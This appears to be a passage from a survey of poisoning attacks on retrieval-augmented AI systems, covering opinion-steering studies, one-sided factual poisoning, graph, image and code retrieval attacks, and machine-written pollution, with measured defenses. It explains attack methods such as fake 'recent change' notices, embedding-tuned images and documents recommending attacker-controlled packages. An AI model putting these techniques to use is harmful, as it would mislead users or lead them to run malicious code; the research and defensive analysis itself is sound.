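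### What happened to readers' opinions

Gong and colleagues tested whether slanted answers change people's opinions in a study of 54 college students, split into two groups of 27. One group used a question-answering system with a clean corpus, and the other used the same system after the attack. The students did not know the study's purpose. Each student asked questions in three rounds on each of two topics, then rated their opinion on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favor).

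| Topic | Side the attack favored | Mean, clean system | Mean, poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | In favor | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonize space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

A difference of 0.16 or 0.17 is about one step on the seven-point scale. Gong and colleagues report no significance test with these means, but Chen and colleagues give the spread of opinions in a similar experiment. If opinions varied as much in Gong and colleagues' experiment, each difference would be roughly two to three times its standard error. It would then be unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be much smaller or larger.

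That similar experiment also used 54 people in two groups of 27. The two papers share several authors, so the studies may not be independent. On the seven-point scale, where 7 is the strongest support, the results were:

| Topic | Side the attack favored | Mean, clean system | Mean, poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | In favor | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
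| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant at the 5% level in a t-test. The published means and spreads imply a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 1.30 points for genetically modified organisms, so that effect could be close to zero. The interval for medical aid in dying is about 1.1 to 3.0 points, which indicates a large effect.

All five comparisons went the way the attacker wanted. If participants were randomly assigned, the attack is the most likely explanation, but neither study describes how it formed the groups, and both compare opinions only after the session. With 27 people per group, a few committed vegetarians in one group would shift the mean noticeably, and ratings taken before the session would have made it possible to correct for this. The studies also don't show how long the change lasts, or whether people would react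 the same way to a question they had already thought about or could look up elsewhere. They support the modest claim that a short session with a slanted assistant can move opinions stated immediately afterwards.

### When every planted document is true

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, removed falsehood from the experiment altogether. Their attacker adds documents that make accurate claims, all for the same side of a contested question. A lobby group or government with genuine arguments to publish could do this without telling a lie. (The audits of deployed assistants cover actual state propaganda.)

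They wrote five questions on each of 42 topics and prepared 588 source-based documents, half in favor and half against. Two people checked 252 of these and, after reviewing the doubtful ones, judged that all contained verifiable claims and took the intended side. If the corpus already holds N documents with arguments on a topic and the attacker adds n, the planted share is

share = n / (N + n)

With N = 30 and n = 7, the average share is 18.9%, the highest they tested. At that level, the attacker had added 294 documents to a corpus of about 52,000, under 1% of the total. As with PoisonedRAG, only the documents that compete for the same question matter.

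GPT-5 mini labeled each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it opposed it. The stance score is the average over all 210 questions, leaving out refusals, which would otherwise look like neutral answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers and the planted documents favored the proposal, the score rose steadily from +0.115 at a planted share of 6.4% to +0.373 at 18.9%. A score of +0.373 means about 78 more supporting than opposing answers out of 210. When the planted documents opposed the proposal, the score fell from −0.129 to −0.325. The answers moved toward whichever side was planted, so a built-in leaning of the model can't explain the result.

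The effect was similar at the highest share for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 4 31B moved as expected, to +0.318, when the documents were in favor, but only to −0.095 when they were against. These models are much more recent than those in the other studies of opinion, and operators normally want them to summarize their sources faithfully.

Checking claims one by one can't detect this attack, because each claim passes. The documents are on topic and resemble honest ones, so an outlier filter is unlikely to catch them. Methods that combine answers from separate passages also fail if most of the passages take the same side.

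### Balancing the evidence

Yang and colleagues' remedy changes which passages reach the model without altering the corpus. A small classifier with 355 million parameters labels each of the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then selects two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, searching down to the 50th-ranked document if a group is short. It also tells the model that the sources may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. The classifier added about 1.5% to the time needed to write an answer on a graphics processor and 16% on an ordinary processor.

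The researchers tested the two parts separately with Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives stance scores, where 0 means supporting and opposing answers are equally common.

| Planted side and share | No defense | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| In favor, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
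| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing accounted for most of the improvement, because an instruction to consider both sides can't supply arguments that the retriever left out. With both parts in place, the remaining tilt was not statistically distinguishable from zero at any of the four shares of planted documents. The improvement was statistically clear at the three higher shares, but the evidence for it was weaker at 6.4%. In the other four models, a small tilt of +0.045 to +0.063 remained when the planted documents were in favor.

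An average score near zero doesn't prove that each answer is balanced, because the average would also be zero if half of the answers were strongly in favor and the other half equally strongly against. The classifier correctly labeled 90.5% of the planted documents on topics it had not seen in training. Most of its overall errors confused support with opposition, the most harmful mistake here. The training and test documents came from the same collection, so the classifier may do worse on ordinary web pages, where authors often don't state their side.

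The fixed quota also suits only open questions, the only kind Yang and colleagues tested. If a system applied it to the question of whether vaccines cause autism, it would reserve two of five places for a discredited claim, and an attacker could fill them with two documents. Even on open questions, the quota controls how many documents each side gets but not their quality. An attacker could plant weak arguments for the side he opposes and write them to rank highly, so that the balancing step passes them to the model.

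## Laboratory attacks on graph, image and code retrieval

The attacks described so far target systems that store text as separate passages. Other systems turn the text into a network of facts, store pictures with captions, or fetch code for a programming assistant. An attack on these systems still requires the system to retrieve the planted material and the model to adopt it, but each kind of system ranks or rewrites the material differently, which blocks some attacks and makes others possible.

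### Why a knowledge graph weakens ordinary planted text

A graph-based RAG system uses a language model to read the corpus before it takes any questions and extract entities, such as people or companies, and the relations between them. "Sam Altman runs OpenAI" becomes two entities joined by one relation. Microsoft's GraphRAG also groups closely connected entities into communities and writes a summary of each.

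To answer a specific question, GraphRAG finds entities whose descriptions have embeddings similar to the question's, then ranks their relations. Relations between two of the selected entities come first, followed by those that involve only one. Within each group, relations rank higher if their entities have many connections. The answering model receives the top-ranked entities and relations, along with community summaries and some of the original text.

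In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG against this design. For each of four fields, they assembled roughly 300 questions that required combining several facts, and they planted five passages per question. GPT-4o-mini built the graph and wrote the answers. The last column shows an attack they designed for graphs.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | Graph attack on GraphRAG |
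|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

They counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, including any the system would have given anyway, so the differences between columns are more informative than the values themselves.

Liang and colleagues give several reasons for the weaker results in the middle column. The model that builds the graph often paraphrases or drops the copied question that helps a PoisonedRAG passage rank. If planted and accurate text fall into the same chunk, the model tends to record the accurate version. A planted claim that does enter the graph is usually attached to an entity with few connections, so it ranks low. *KEPo* (2026), which also proposes an attack on graphs, gives the same explanation, that ordinary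 planted text ends up in isolated parts of the graph that the system rarely retrieves.

### One false relation behind many questions

An attacker can also corrupt the answers to several questions by changing one relation in a graph. "Where did the head of OpenAI study?" and "Where was the head of OpenAI born?" both depend on the relation between Altman and OpenAI. If the graph lists Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, both answers will be wrong, and the system can fill them in with accurate facts about Cook that the attacker didn't have to write.

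GRAGPoison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, uses a language model to break each target question into steps and guess which relations the graph must contain. It picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside and repeats until every question is covered. For each chosen relation, it plants text that states a false replacement, presents it as a recent change and gives a reason for the change. It also plants text linking the false entity to supporting entities, so that the false entity has more connections and ranks higher. The attacker sees neither the corpus nor the graph, but knowing the graph would improve the attack by only about 2 to 8 percentage points.

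Supporting links matter most, and going from none to three raised the success rate by 40 to 60 points. The framing of the change also mattered, as success fell by 18 points on average without the claim of a later date and by 12 without the explanation. The same kind of false correction worked against plain passages.

The table shows that GRAGPoison succeeds against GraphRAG about as often as PoisonedRAG does against ordinary RAG. The graph therefore did little to stop an attack designed for it, though it did protect against one that ignored it. Rewording the questions lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 3 points, presumably because the reworded questions still lead to the same entities.

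Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. According to its introduction, GRAGPoison plants 68% less text than PoisonedRAG, but the reported token counts show a saving of 16% to 32% when GPT-4o wrote the text and 37% to 58% when Llama 3.1 8B did. In a second test, an attack succeeded only if it produced a wrong answer chosen in advance, and GRAGPoison scored 74% to 95%. PoisonedRAG's scores on this test are identical to its scores for producing any wrong answer, which would require every wrong answer to have been the chosen one.

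The most effective defense the researchers tried was adding a trust rating to every text in the corpus. It cut GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. But they rated planted texts 3 out of 5 and clean texts 5 out of 5, which required knowing which texts were planted. An operator would have to infer that from each text's source.

An attacker who can edit existing documents needs even less text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports over 93% success for an attack that changes a few words to make the system give a false answer of the attacker's choice. A second attack, which breaks the graph into fragments, cut accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the corpus. Both need editing rights, which an attacker might have on a wiki but probably not in a company's archive.

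### A test on building regulations

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), compared text and graph attacks on LightRAG, which retrieves from both ordinary passages and a graph. The corpus was the UK government's guidance on building regulations, split into 850 passages, from which the system extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, answered 150 questions about values such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

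The thesis counts an attack as successful only if the answer gives the attacker's value and omits the correct one, so a refusal doesn't count. With five planted passages per question, a text attack modeled on PoisonedRAG succeeded in at least two of three runs on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). An attack aimed at shared relations, also with five passages, succeeded on 22 (15%). The prediction registered before the experiments was that the relation attack would do better. The gap isn't statistically clear after correction for multiple tests, so the safer conclusion is that targeting the graph didn't help.

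This was only a partial retest of GRAGPoison. To allow a direct comparison between text and graph, the graph attack left out the claim of a recent change, which was the most effective part of the framing in the earlier tests. Both rates are also far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for PoisonedRAG, but this test used a different model, a different scoring rule and more evidence (20 passages per question instead of five), so the drop can't be attributed to the graph.

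A single planted passage reached the model every time. Planting five instead of one raised the planted share of cited sources from about 22% to 42%, and the share of answers that gave the attacker's value and not the correct one from about 13% to 24%. As with plain passages, the share of evidence that is planted matters even when retrieval is certain.

One attack in the thesis planted a fake notice of a 2026 amendment for three questions. All 18 answers repeated the false value and described it as the current rule, but strict scoring counted none of them as successes because they also mentioned the old value. A builder who followed those answers would use the wrong figure.

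The thesis then tested three defenses in every combination on the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 untouched ones. The first defense lowers the ranking of passages from documents outside an official list. The second removes graph relations that contradict a table of verified values. The third uses a separate model to check each sentence of the answer against its cited source and withholds the answer if the source doesn't support it.

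| Defense | Attack success | Answers withheld | Correct answers to poisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% |
| Source list | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

Using all three defenses together gives the lowest attack success rate, but it makes the system nearly useless because it withholds four answers in five. On questions that were not attacked, the answer check alone cut accuracy from 90% to 15%, while accuracy with the source list was 92%.

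The source list ranks every unregistered document lower, whether true or false, and would let through a false document that an insider had registered. To measure how this rule affects genuine documents, the thesis added a real 2026 amendment without registering it. The filter kept the amendment's passages from the model, yet the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was registered and 3 when it was absent. The amendment's wording had reached the model through the graph's descriptions of entities and relations, which don't record the document they came from.

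Planted claims can take the same route. In every attack that succeeded despite the source list, the answer cited no planted passage, and in two cases that the thesis traced, the false claim was in the graph descriptions. An operator who deletes a poisoned document from such a system must therefore also remove the descriptions derived from it, for instance by rebuilding the graph.

Yingyan He also wrote three adaptive attacks, each designed to evade one of the defenses. Without any defense, they succeeded in 12%, 0.5% and 9% of answers, compared with 16% for the original attack, the control. The weakest could be built for only 32 of the 72 questions. With all three defenses on, no planted passage from any attack reached the model, so that test couldn't show whether adapting helps. With only the answer check on, the attack built to evade it again did no better than the control. These results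 are weak evidence that the defenses resist adaptive attackers, since the adapted attacks were no stronger than the original even without a defense.

### Pictures and captions

Multimodal RAG stores pictures with captions or longer descriptions. Its retriever usually builds on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives a picture and its matching caption similar embeddings, so the two kinds of content share one space and a typed question can find a photograph. For a question q and a picture v, the score is

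s(q, v) = cos(f_text(q), f_image(v))

The attacker's task depends on which parts of a stored item the system ranks. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which the user submits a picture with a question, such as a photograph of the White House with the question "Which building is this?" The retriever scores each stored picture and its text as a unit. The attacker therefore needs a pair that ranks above the legitimate pairs and whose text leads the model to the false answer, such as "Buckingham Palace".

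The simpler attack pairs the user's own picture with a copy of the user's question and a false description. The second attack is meant to get past human moderators. An image generator makes a picture that fits the false description, and the attacker then adjusts its pixels until its embedding is close to that of the user's picture. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters to do this.

They planted five pairs for each of 50 questions in a collection of 481,782 pairs, and the system retrieved three pairs per question. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first attack succeeded 98% of the time on average and the second 90%. In another collection of 335,135 pairs, the rates were 94% and 86%. A version of PoisonedRAG that copied the question into the text and used an ordinary generated picture succeeded on 0% to 2% of questions, so well-matched text doesn't compensate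 for a poorly matched picture.

Liu and colleagues say the first attack requires no access to the system, but it assumes that the attacker has the exact picture the user will submit. That is plausible for a product photo that many people copy from a shop's website, but not for a picture that someone has just taken with a phone. Because the attacker plants five pairs and the system retrieves three, the model may also see no genuine evidence. Liu and colleagues warn about false diagnoses from medical systems, but their tests used general question sets about landmarks and other well-known subjects.

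Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, studied text questions answered from pictures, planting one picture and caption per question. The retriever ranks pictures only. In some versions, a vision-language model then reads each picture with its caption and judges whether it is relevant. The picture must therefore get past the retriever. The caption must carry the false claim and, in those versions, help the picture pass the relevance check.

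An attacker with no knowledge of the system used GPT-4 to write a false caption and an image generator to illustrate it. The highest success rate was 46.4%, on the MultimodalQA dataset. An attacker who had the retriever's parameters could also tune the image, and reached 56.8%. The relevance check helped the attacker without access, because a plausible false caption looks relevant. With LLaVA, that attacker's success rate rose from 22.4% without the check to 40.0% when the checking model also read the captions.

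On a second set, WebQA, the system retrieved the tuned pair for up to 99.8% of questions, but the attack's success rate never exceeded 23%. The model received two pairs for each WebQA question, so a genuine pair could contradict the planted one. The system also answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly before the attack. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that both of their answering models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, got wrong without retrieval, so the models had little knowledge of their own that could contradict the false claim.

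They also built a single picture that ranks highly for every question. This works because picture and question embeddings form two separate clusters in the shared space. Suppose a question has the embedding (0, 1) and the right photograph has (0.95, 0.31), which gives a cosine of 0.31. A planted picture tuned to (0.31, 0.95) scores 0.95, so it outranks the right photograph, and it will do the same for questions with nearby embeddings. The paper's abstract reports that one such item cuts accuracy to 0%. That figure comes from a test on WebQA with full access to the retriever, the relevance checker and the answering model. On MultimodalQA, the same attack left accuracy between 1.6% and 23.2%.

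Checking that each picture matched its caption caught none of the planted pairs, because the attacker had made them match. A detector that combined signs of odd wording and altered pixels caught 3% to 10% of the planted pairs, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of genuine pairs.

### How the results compare with attacks on plain text

| Store and attack | What the attacker needs | Planted items | Success rate |
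|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, GRAGPoison (Liang and colleagues) | The questions | Three texts per false relation, plus text for five supporting entities; each relation covers 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average | 76–96%, any wrong answer |
| Graph, edited text (*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*) | Editing rights | A few changed words | Over 93%, chosen answer |
| Graph and passages, text attack (He) | The questions | 5 passages per question | 22%, strict scoring |
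| Graph and passages, graph attack (He) | The questions and some knowledge of the graph | 5 passages per question | 15%, strict scoring |
| Picture and text, user's picture reused (Liu and colleagues) | The question and the exact picture | 5 pairs per question | 94–98% |
| Picture and text, matching picture (Liu and colleagues) | The same, plus the retriever's parameters | 5 pairs per question | 86–90% |
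| Picture and caption, untuned (Ha and colleagues) | The question | 1 pair per question | Up to 46% |
| Picture and caption, tuned (Ha and colleagues) | The same, plus the retriever's parameters | 1 pair per question | Up to 57% |

The scoring rules differ too much to rank the stores by how easy they are to poison. Still, some findings from plain text carry over. Retrieval alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed, as the WebQA results show, and false claims of a recent change work in graphs as well as in passages. Copying the question is less reliable, because it helps much less when a model rewrites the text into a graph and fails when the picture counts towards the score. Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimized for one text retriever almost always failed on another, but pictures that Ha and colleagues tuned for CLIP on single questions still worked on two related retrievers,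 OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

### Code that someone will run

Programming assistants often retrieve documentation and example code before writing a program. Xu and colleagues list attacks that plant false examples, documentation or dependencies (the outside packages a program needs). In one kind, the planted example contains a security weakness, which the assistant copies into otherwise working code. In the other, planted documentation recommends a package that the attacker controls.

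*ImportSnare* (2025) studies the second kind. The attacker uploads a malicious package to a public platform such as PyPI, which distributes Python packages, and adds documents that recommend it to the collection that the assistant searches. He can't change existing documents or read the parameters of the retriever or the language model. He doesn't know the exact questions, but he has a large sample of typical ones, as in the attacks that aim one passage at many questions.

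A related attack, RAG-Pull, changes the user's request so that its embedding moves towards code the attacker has chosen. Xu and colleagues therefore class it as retrieval manipulation rather than corpus poisoning.

Attacks on code retrieval do harm differently because a computer runs the output. A false answer about OpenAI's chief executive does damage only if a reader believes it and acts on it, but a malicious package can do damage as soon as someone installs or runs it, using that person's account to reach files and passwords. The rest of the program may do what the user asked, so the code would pass an ordinary test of whether it works.

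This argument depends on *ImportSnare*'s assumption that developers don't know the official package names, copy the suggested code and run it straight away. As evidence that developers rely on AI for code, the paper notes that monthly questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow have fallen to 2009 levels. That shows where people ask for help but not whether they check the answers. A coding agent that installs packages by itself would remove the human check.

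Unlike with most facts, a program can compare each package name with an approved list before any code runs, much as the building regulations test used a source list to admit only registered documents. The list won't catch a security weakness copied into the code itself, which takes a code review or an analysis tool to find.

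## Simulations of a corpus filled with machine-written falsehoods

Someone who wants to mislead people about a subject can have a language model write many fluent articles and publish them all, without tuning passages to a retriever, much as the propaganda networks covered in the audits of deployed assistants mass-publish theirs. People also unknowingly publish mistakes that language models make. Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, simulated both cases by mixing machine-written documents into large corpora and measuring how many questions a system still answered correctly.

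### Deliberate falsehoods and honest errors

The threat model separates deliberate disinformation from the errors a model makes when answering an honest question. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) wrote documents in four ways, one as an honest attempt to answer and three as deliberate disinformation. One test question asked for the minimum COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that would satisfy the American health official Anthony Fauci in June 2020. The correct answer is 70 to 75 percent, and the chosen false answer was 50 percent.

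The study used 1,500 Natural Questions queries with the 21-million-passage Wikipedia corpus, and 1,534 questions on COVID-19 news with 3.3 million news passages. For each question, it added one document written by GPT-3.5. It tested four systems, each combining a retriever (BM25 keyword search or DPR) with a model that wrote the answers (FiD, an older model that read 100 passages, or GPT-3.5, which read ten). The table gives the range of relative losses across the four systems, so a fall from 40% to 30% accuracy counts as a 25% loss.

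| What GPT-3.5 wrote | Accuracy lost, Wikipedia questions | Accuracy lost, COVID-19 news |
|---|---|---|
| An honest background document, with any errors it happened to make | 0–6% | 15–39% |
| An article supporting the false answer | 15–20% | 33–59% |
| A genuine article with a few details changed | 14–32% | 18–25% |
| Ten rewordings of the false answer | 36–87% | 50–74% |

The 87% in the paper's abstract is the relative drop in accuracy for one combination, BM25 with GPT-3.5, which fell from 28.2% to 3.5%. The ten rewordings are also the least like ordinary pollution. They repeat the question's words, which suits keyword search, and they reached BM25's top ten for 97% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 49% for DPR. Zou and colleagues later used a similar technique in PoisonedRAG, copying the question itself.

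The honest documents did little damage on Wikipedia questions, although DPR put them in the top ten for 63% of those questions. Most of what GPT-3.5 wrote on these subjects was presumably true. It was probably less accurate about the news, and the news corpus also had less correct information to counter its errors. At least one of the top 100 passages contained the right answer for 58% of the news questions and 83% of the Wikipedia questions.

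These figures are losses of accuracy, not attack success rates.

### How large the dose was

The added documents made up at most about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus and 0.1% of the news corpus. As with PoisonedRAG, these small percentages are misleading because every test question had a document written for it. If r is the share of users' questions on which someone has published such a document, overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on polluted questions, weighted by r, and accuracy on clean questions, weighted by 1 − r, like the average that hid the retriever backdoors.

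With BM25 and GPT-3.5, accuracy falls from 28.2% to the published 3.5% when machine-written falsehoods affect every question (r = 1). If they affected only 1% of questions (r = 0.01), overall accuracy would be 0.99 × 28.2 + 0.01 × 3.5 = 28.0%, a drop that few operators would notice. The simulation measures the two accuracies, but the researchers chose r. The results therefore show how accuracy changes with a given amount of pollution, not how polluted Wikipedia or the news is.

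### Detection, warnings and voting

Pan and colleagues tried three mitigations. The first was a classifier that separates machine-written passages from human-written ones. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random machine-written passage higher than a random human-written one, so guessing would give 50%. The classifier scored 91% to 100% when trained on documents from the same experiment, but 51% to 65% when trained on other GPT-written text in the style of Wikipedia. Defenders seldom have samples of an attacker's output, so they could expect results closer to the lower figures. The classifier also detects only whether a machine wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true. Three students who rated 50 fake passages and 50 from Wikipedia were right only 57% of the time.

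The second mitigation warned the model that some passages might be misleading. The third, majority voting, divided the retrieved passages into five groups of ten, had GPT-3.5 answer from each group separately, and took the most common answer. The table gives accuracy on Wikipedia questions with DPR, which was 37.1% with the clean corpus.

| Deliberate falsehood | No defense | Warning | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
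| Article supporting the false answer | 30.1% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Genuine article with details changed | 27.3% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| Ten rewordings | 23.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |

The warning, averaged over five wordings, helped in one case, hurt in another and made no difference in a third. Voting recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy but required five model calls per question. Pan and colleagues reported the best voting configuration they tried, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Later methods built on the same idea come with proofs, which the section on aggregation covers.

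Giving the model more passages didn't help in these simulations. A false article was among DPR's top ten results for 50% of the Wikipedia questions and among its top 100 for 82%, so a longer list also let in more falsehoods. More passages did weaken the PoisonedRAG attack, whose planted passages were nearly all in the top five already.

### Retrievers that rank machine-written text higher

Machine-written text may have an advantage in retrieval even when nobody optimizes it. Sunhao Dai and colleagues first reported that neural retrievers prefer it to human text with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias. To test for it, researchers have a language model rewrite every passage, put both versions in one corpus, and see which ranks higher. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result with four retrievers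 on two datasets. They measure the preference as

Δ = 100 × (H − L) / ((H + L) / 2)

where H is the ranking score for the human versions and L the score for the machine versions. (The paper prints the formula without the division by 2, but its figures include it.) A negative Δ means that machine text ranks higher. With one relevant passage per question, the score at the first position is simply the percentage of questions for which that version came first.

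All four retrievers had been through training on MS-MARCO, the usual last step in building a retriever. To find out whether this caused the bias, Xion and Nejdl took retrievers that had seen no labeled questions and trained them on different material. These are the results for Contriever on a version of Natural Questions:

| Contriever's last training step | Human version first | Machine version first | Δ |
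|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain text only) | 23.5% | 19.6% | +17.7 |
| MS-MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% | −22.6 |
| The same dataset, human text | 41.7% | 14.6% | +96.4 |
| The same dataset, rewritten by Llama 2 | 22.1% | 36.7% | −49.7 |

Whether a retriever favors human or machine text depends on its training. After training on MS-MARCO, four retrievers tested on two datasets favored machine text at the first position in seven of eight cases. Many public retrievers have had this training, so the bias is probably common in practice, though an operator could reduce it.

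Its cause is less clear. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes it to retrievers overrating text with low perplexity, which machine text usually has. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring how often a retriever gave the higher score to the version that was more predictable to it. The rate stayed near 50%, which is chance, and was 42% for Contriever on one dataset. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead proposes that surface features of the training passages happen to predict relevance and that retrievers learn them as a shortcut. This fits the table better, because the direction of the bias would then depend on the training data.

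These tests suggest that a false article written by a machine may outrank an accurate one written by a person partly because of its style. They don't show that retrievers rank falsehoods higher for being false, because the passages compared had the same content.

### Generated text that re-enters the corpus

People publish what assistants tell them, and assistants may later retrieve it. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated this loop with 200 questions from each of four question sets. Five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-13B, answered every question, and their answers were added to the corpus before the next round. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth on the two sets for which the paper gives figures, but the models' accuracy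 barely changed.

The two findings are compatible. When the model was right, its own correct answers filled the results. When it was wrong, its errors pushed out human passages that could have corrected it, but it had already been getting those questions wrong. In later rounds, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong. The harm is to users who try to check a wrong answer, because the search results now repeat the mistake.

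They also ran the loop with deliberate falsehoods. Before the first round, each of the five models wrote a document supporting a chosen wrong answer, using the method of Pan and colleagues. The models complied only partly, and on average 48% to 64% of the documents supported that answer. Even so, on two of the four sets the systems gave the planted answer more often than the correct one. Its influence lasted through all ten rounds, although correct answers recovered slightly. BM25 was the most resistant of the four retrieval methods tested.

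In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions with no single correct answer. They turned a model's answer into an article, added it to the model's sources and asked the question again, for up to 30 rounds. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first named xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds it named him in all of them and no longer mentioned Ninja, whom it had often named before. Repeated runs kept different names, so much of what survives depends on chance.

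The models cited their own articles more often than the original sources, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. Without the models' articles, no collapse occurred. The experiment measured lost variety rather than error, and it left out the new human writing that would keep appearing on the real web. Its relevance to poisoning is indirect. If a claim can take over by chance, one planted early might too, but Druck and Smith didn't test this.

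### A dose-response curve with newer models

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, varied the dose step by step. For each of 1,000 MS-MARCO questions they collected ten web pages through Google and added up to 20 documents written by GPT-5-nano, which also wrote the answers. In one scenario the new documents were competent summaries of the web pages. In the other, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles and replaced facts in them with plausible errors. The results with BM25 were:

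| Machine-written share of the pool | Summaries: share of top ten | Summaries: answer accuracy | False articles: share of top ten | False articles: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 43% | 69.5% | 14% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 68% | 69.1% | 24% | 66.8% |
| 67% | 81% | 67.7% | 19% | 65.6% |

At every dose, the summaries made up a larger share of the top ten than of the pool. Accuracy hardly changed, because the summaries were mostly as good as the pages they replaced. The false articles were underrepresented in the top ten and lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points. When a language model ranked the documents instead, false articles made up less than 0.1% of the top ten.

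This effect is much milder than in the 2023 results, but better models are only part of the explanation. The judging model found that 38% of the "false" articles still agreed with the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original web pages. The simulation also changed facts one article at a time, so the false articles may have contradicted one another. An attacker would make them agree, so the curve describes careless pollution better than a deliberate campaign.

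### False evidence and leading questions about health

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle false documents about health, a subject on which developers train them to resist misinformation. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already marked web documents on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added documents that language models had generated by six methods. The most effective method, called Liar, was to write a document from scratch to support the wrong answer.

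Each prompt contained one document and one question. Each question was asked in three ways: neutrally, presupposing the correct answer, and presupposing the wrong one. In the misleading version for a useless treatment, the user said that their doctor had recommended it and asked how it works. The table shows how often GPT-5 took the correct side.

| Questions | Document in the prompt | Wording presupposes the truth | Neutral wording | Wording presupposes the error |
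|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health | None | 85% | 82% | 67% |
| General health | Helpful | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| General health | Harmful, written by people | 47% | 43% | 37% |
| General health | Liar | 0.4% | 3% | 2% |
| COVID-19 | None | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| COVID-19 | Helpful | 86% | 95% | 96% |
| COVID-19 | Harmful, written by people | 77% | 80% | 74% |
| COVID-19 | Liar | 44% | 31% | 23% |

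Comparing cells across a row shows the effect of the wording, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of the document. On general health questions with neutral wording, a Liar document lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 79 points. Misleading wording without any document lowered it by about 15 points, or four questions out of 27. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored at most 4.4% on neutrally worded general health questions when given Liar documents.

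Amirshahi and colleagues state that questions worded in line with the truth always gave the best results, followed by neutral and then misleading wording, but their own tables contain exceptions. For instance, with a helpful document on COVID-19, GPT-5 did worst when the question presupposed the truth. The paper's narrow confidence intervals also overstate its precision, because the hundreds of documents cover only 49 questions.

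All models resisted false documents better on questions about COVID-19. The researchers suggest this is because developers concentrated their safety training on the pandemic. The COVID-19 questions may also have been better known, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

In further tests with GPT-4.1 on general health, when the question presupposed the truth, adding a helpful document alongside a Liar document raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 39% or 45%, depending on the order of the two documents. Accuracy was close to 100% with eight helpful passages and two false ones, but 4% with eight Liar passages and two helpful ones.

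The researchers then had a ranking model choose the ten best passages from the whole collection, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral general health questions correctly. About 94% of the chosen passages were adversarial, but adversarial documents already made up 77% of the collection, which held six of them for every helpful one.

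## Comparative studies of how realistic the laboratory attacks are

High success rates in the laboratory depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker can add documents to the corpus, usually knows the question's wording and sometimes knows the retriever. The corpus tends to contain few passages that give the correct answer, the system does not re-rank the results, and the answering model is often a generation or two old. Comparative studies relax these assumptions and measure how much the success rates fall.

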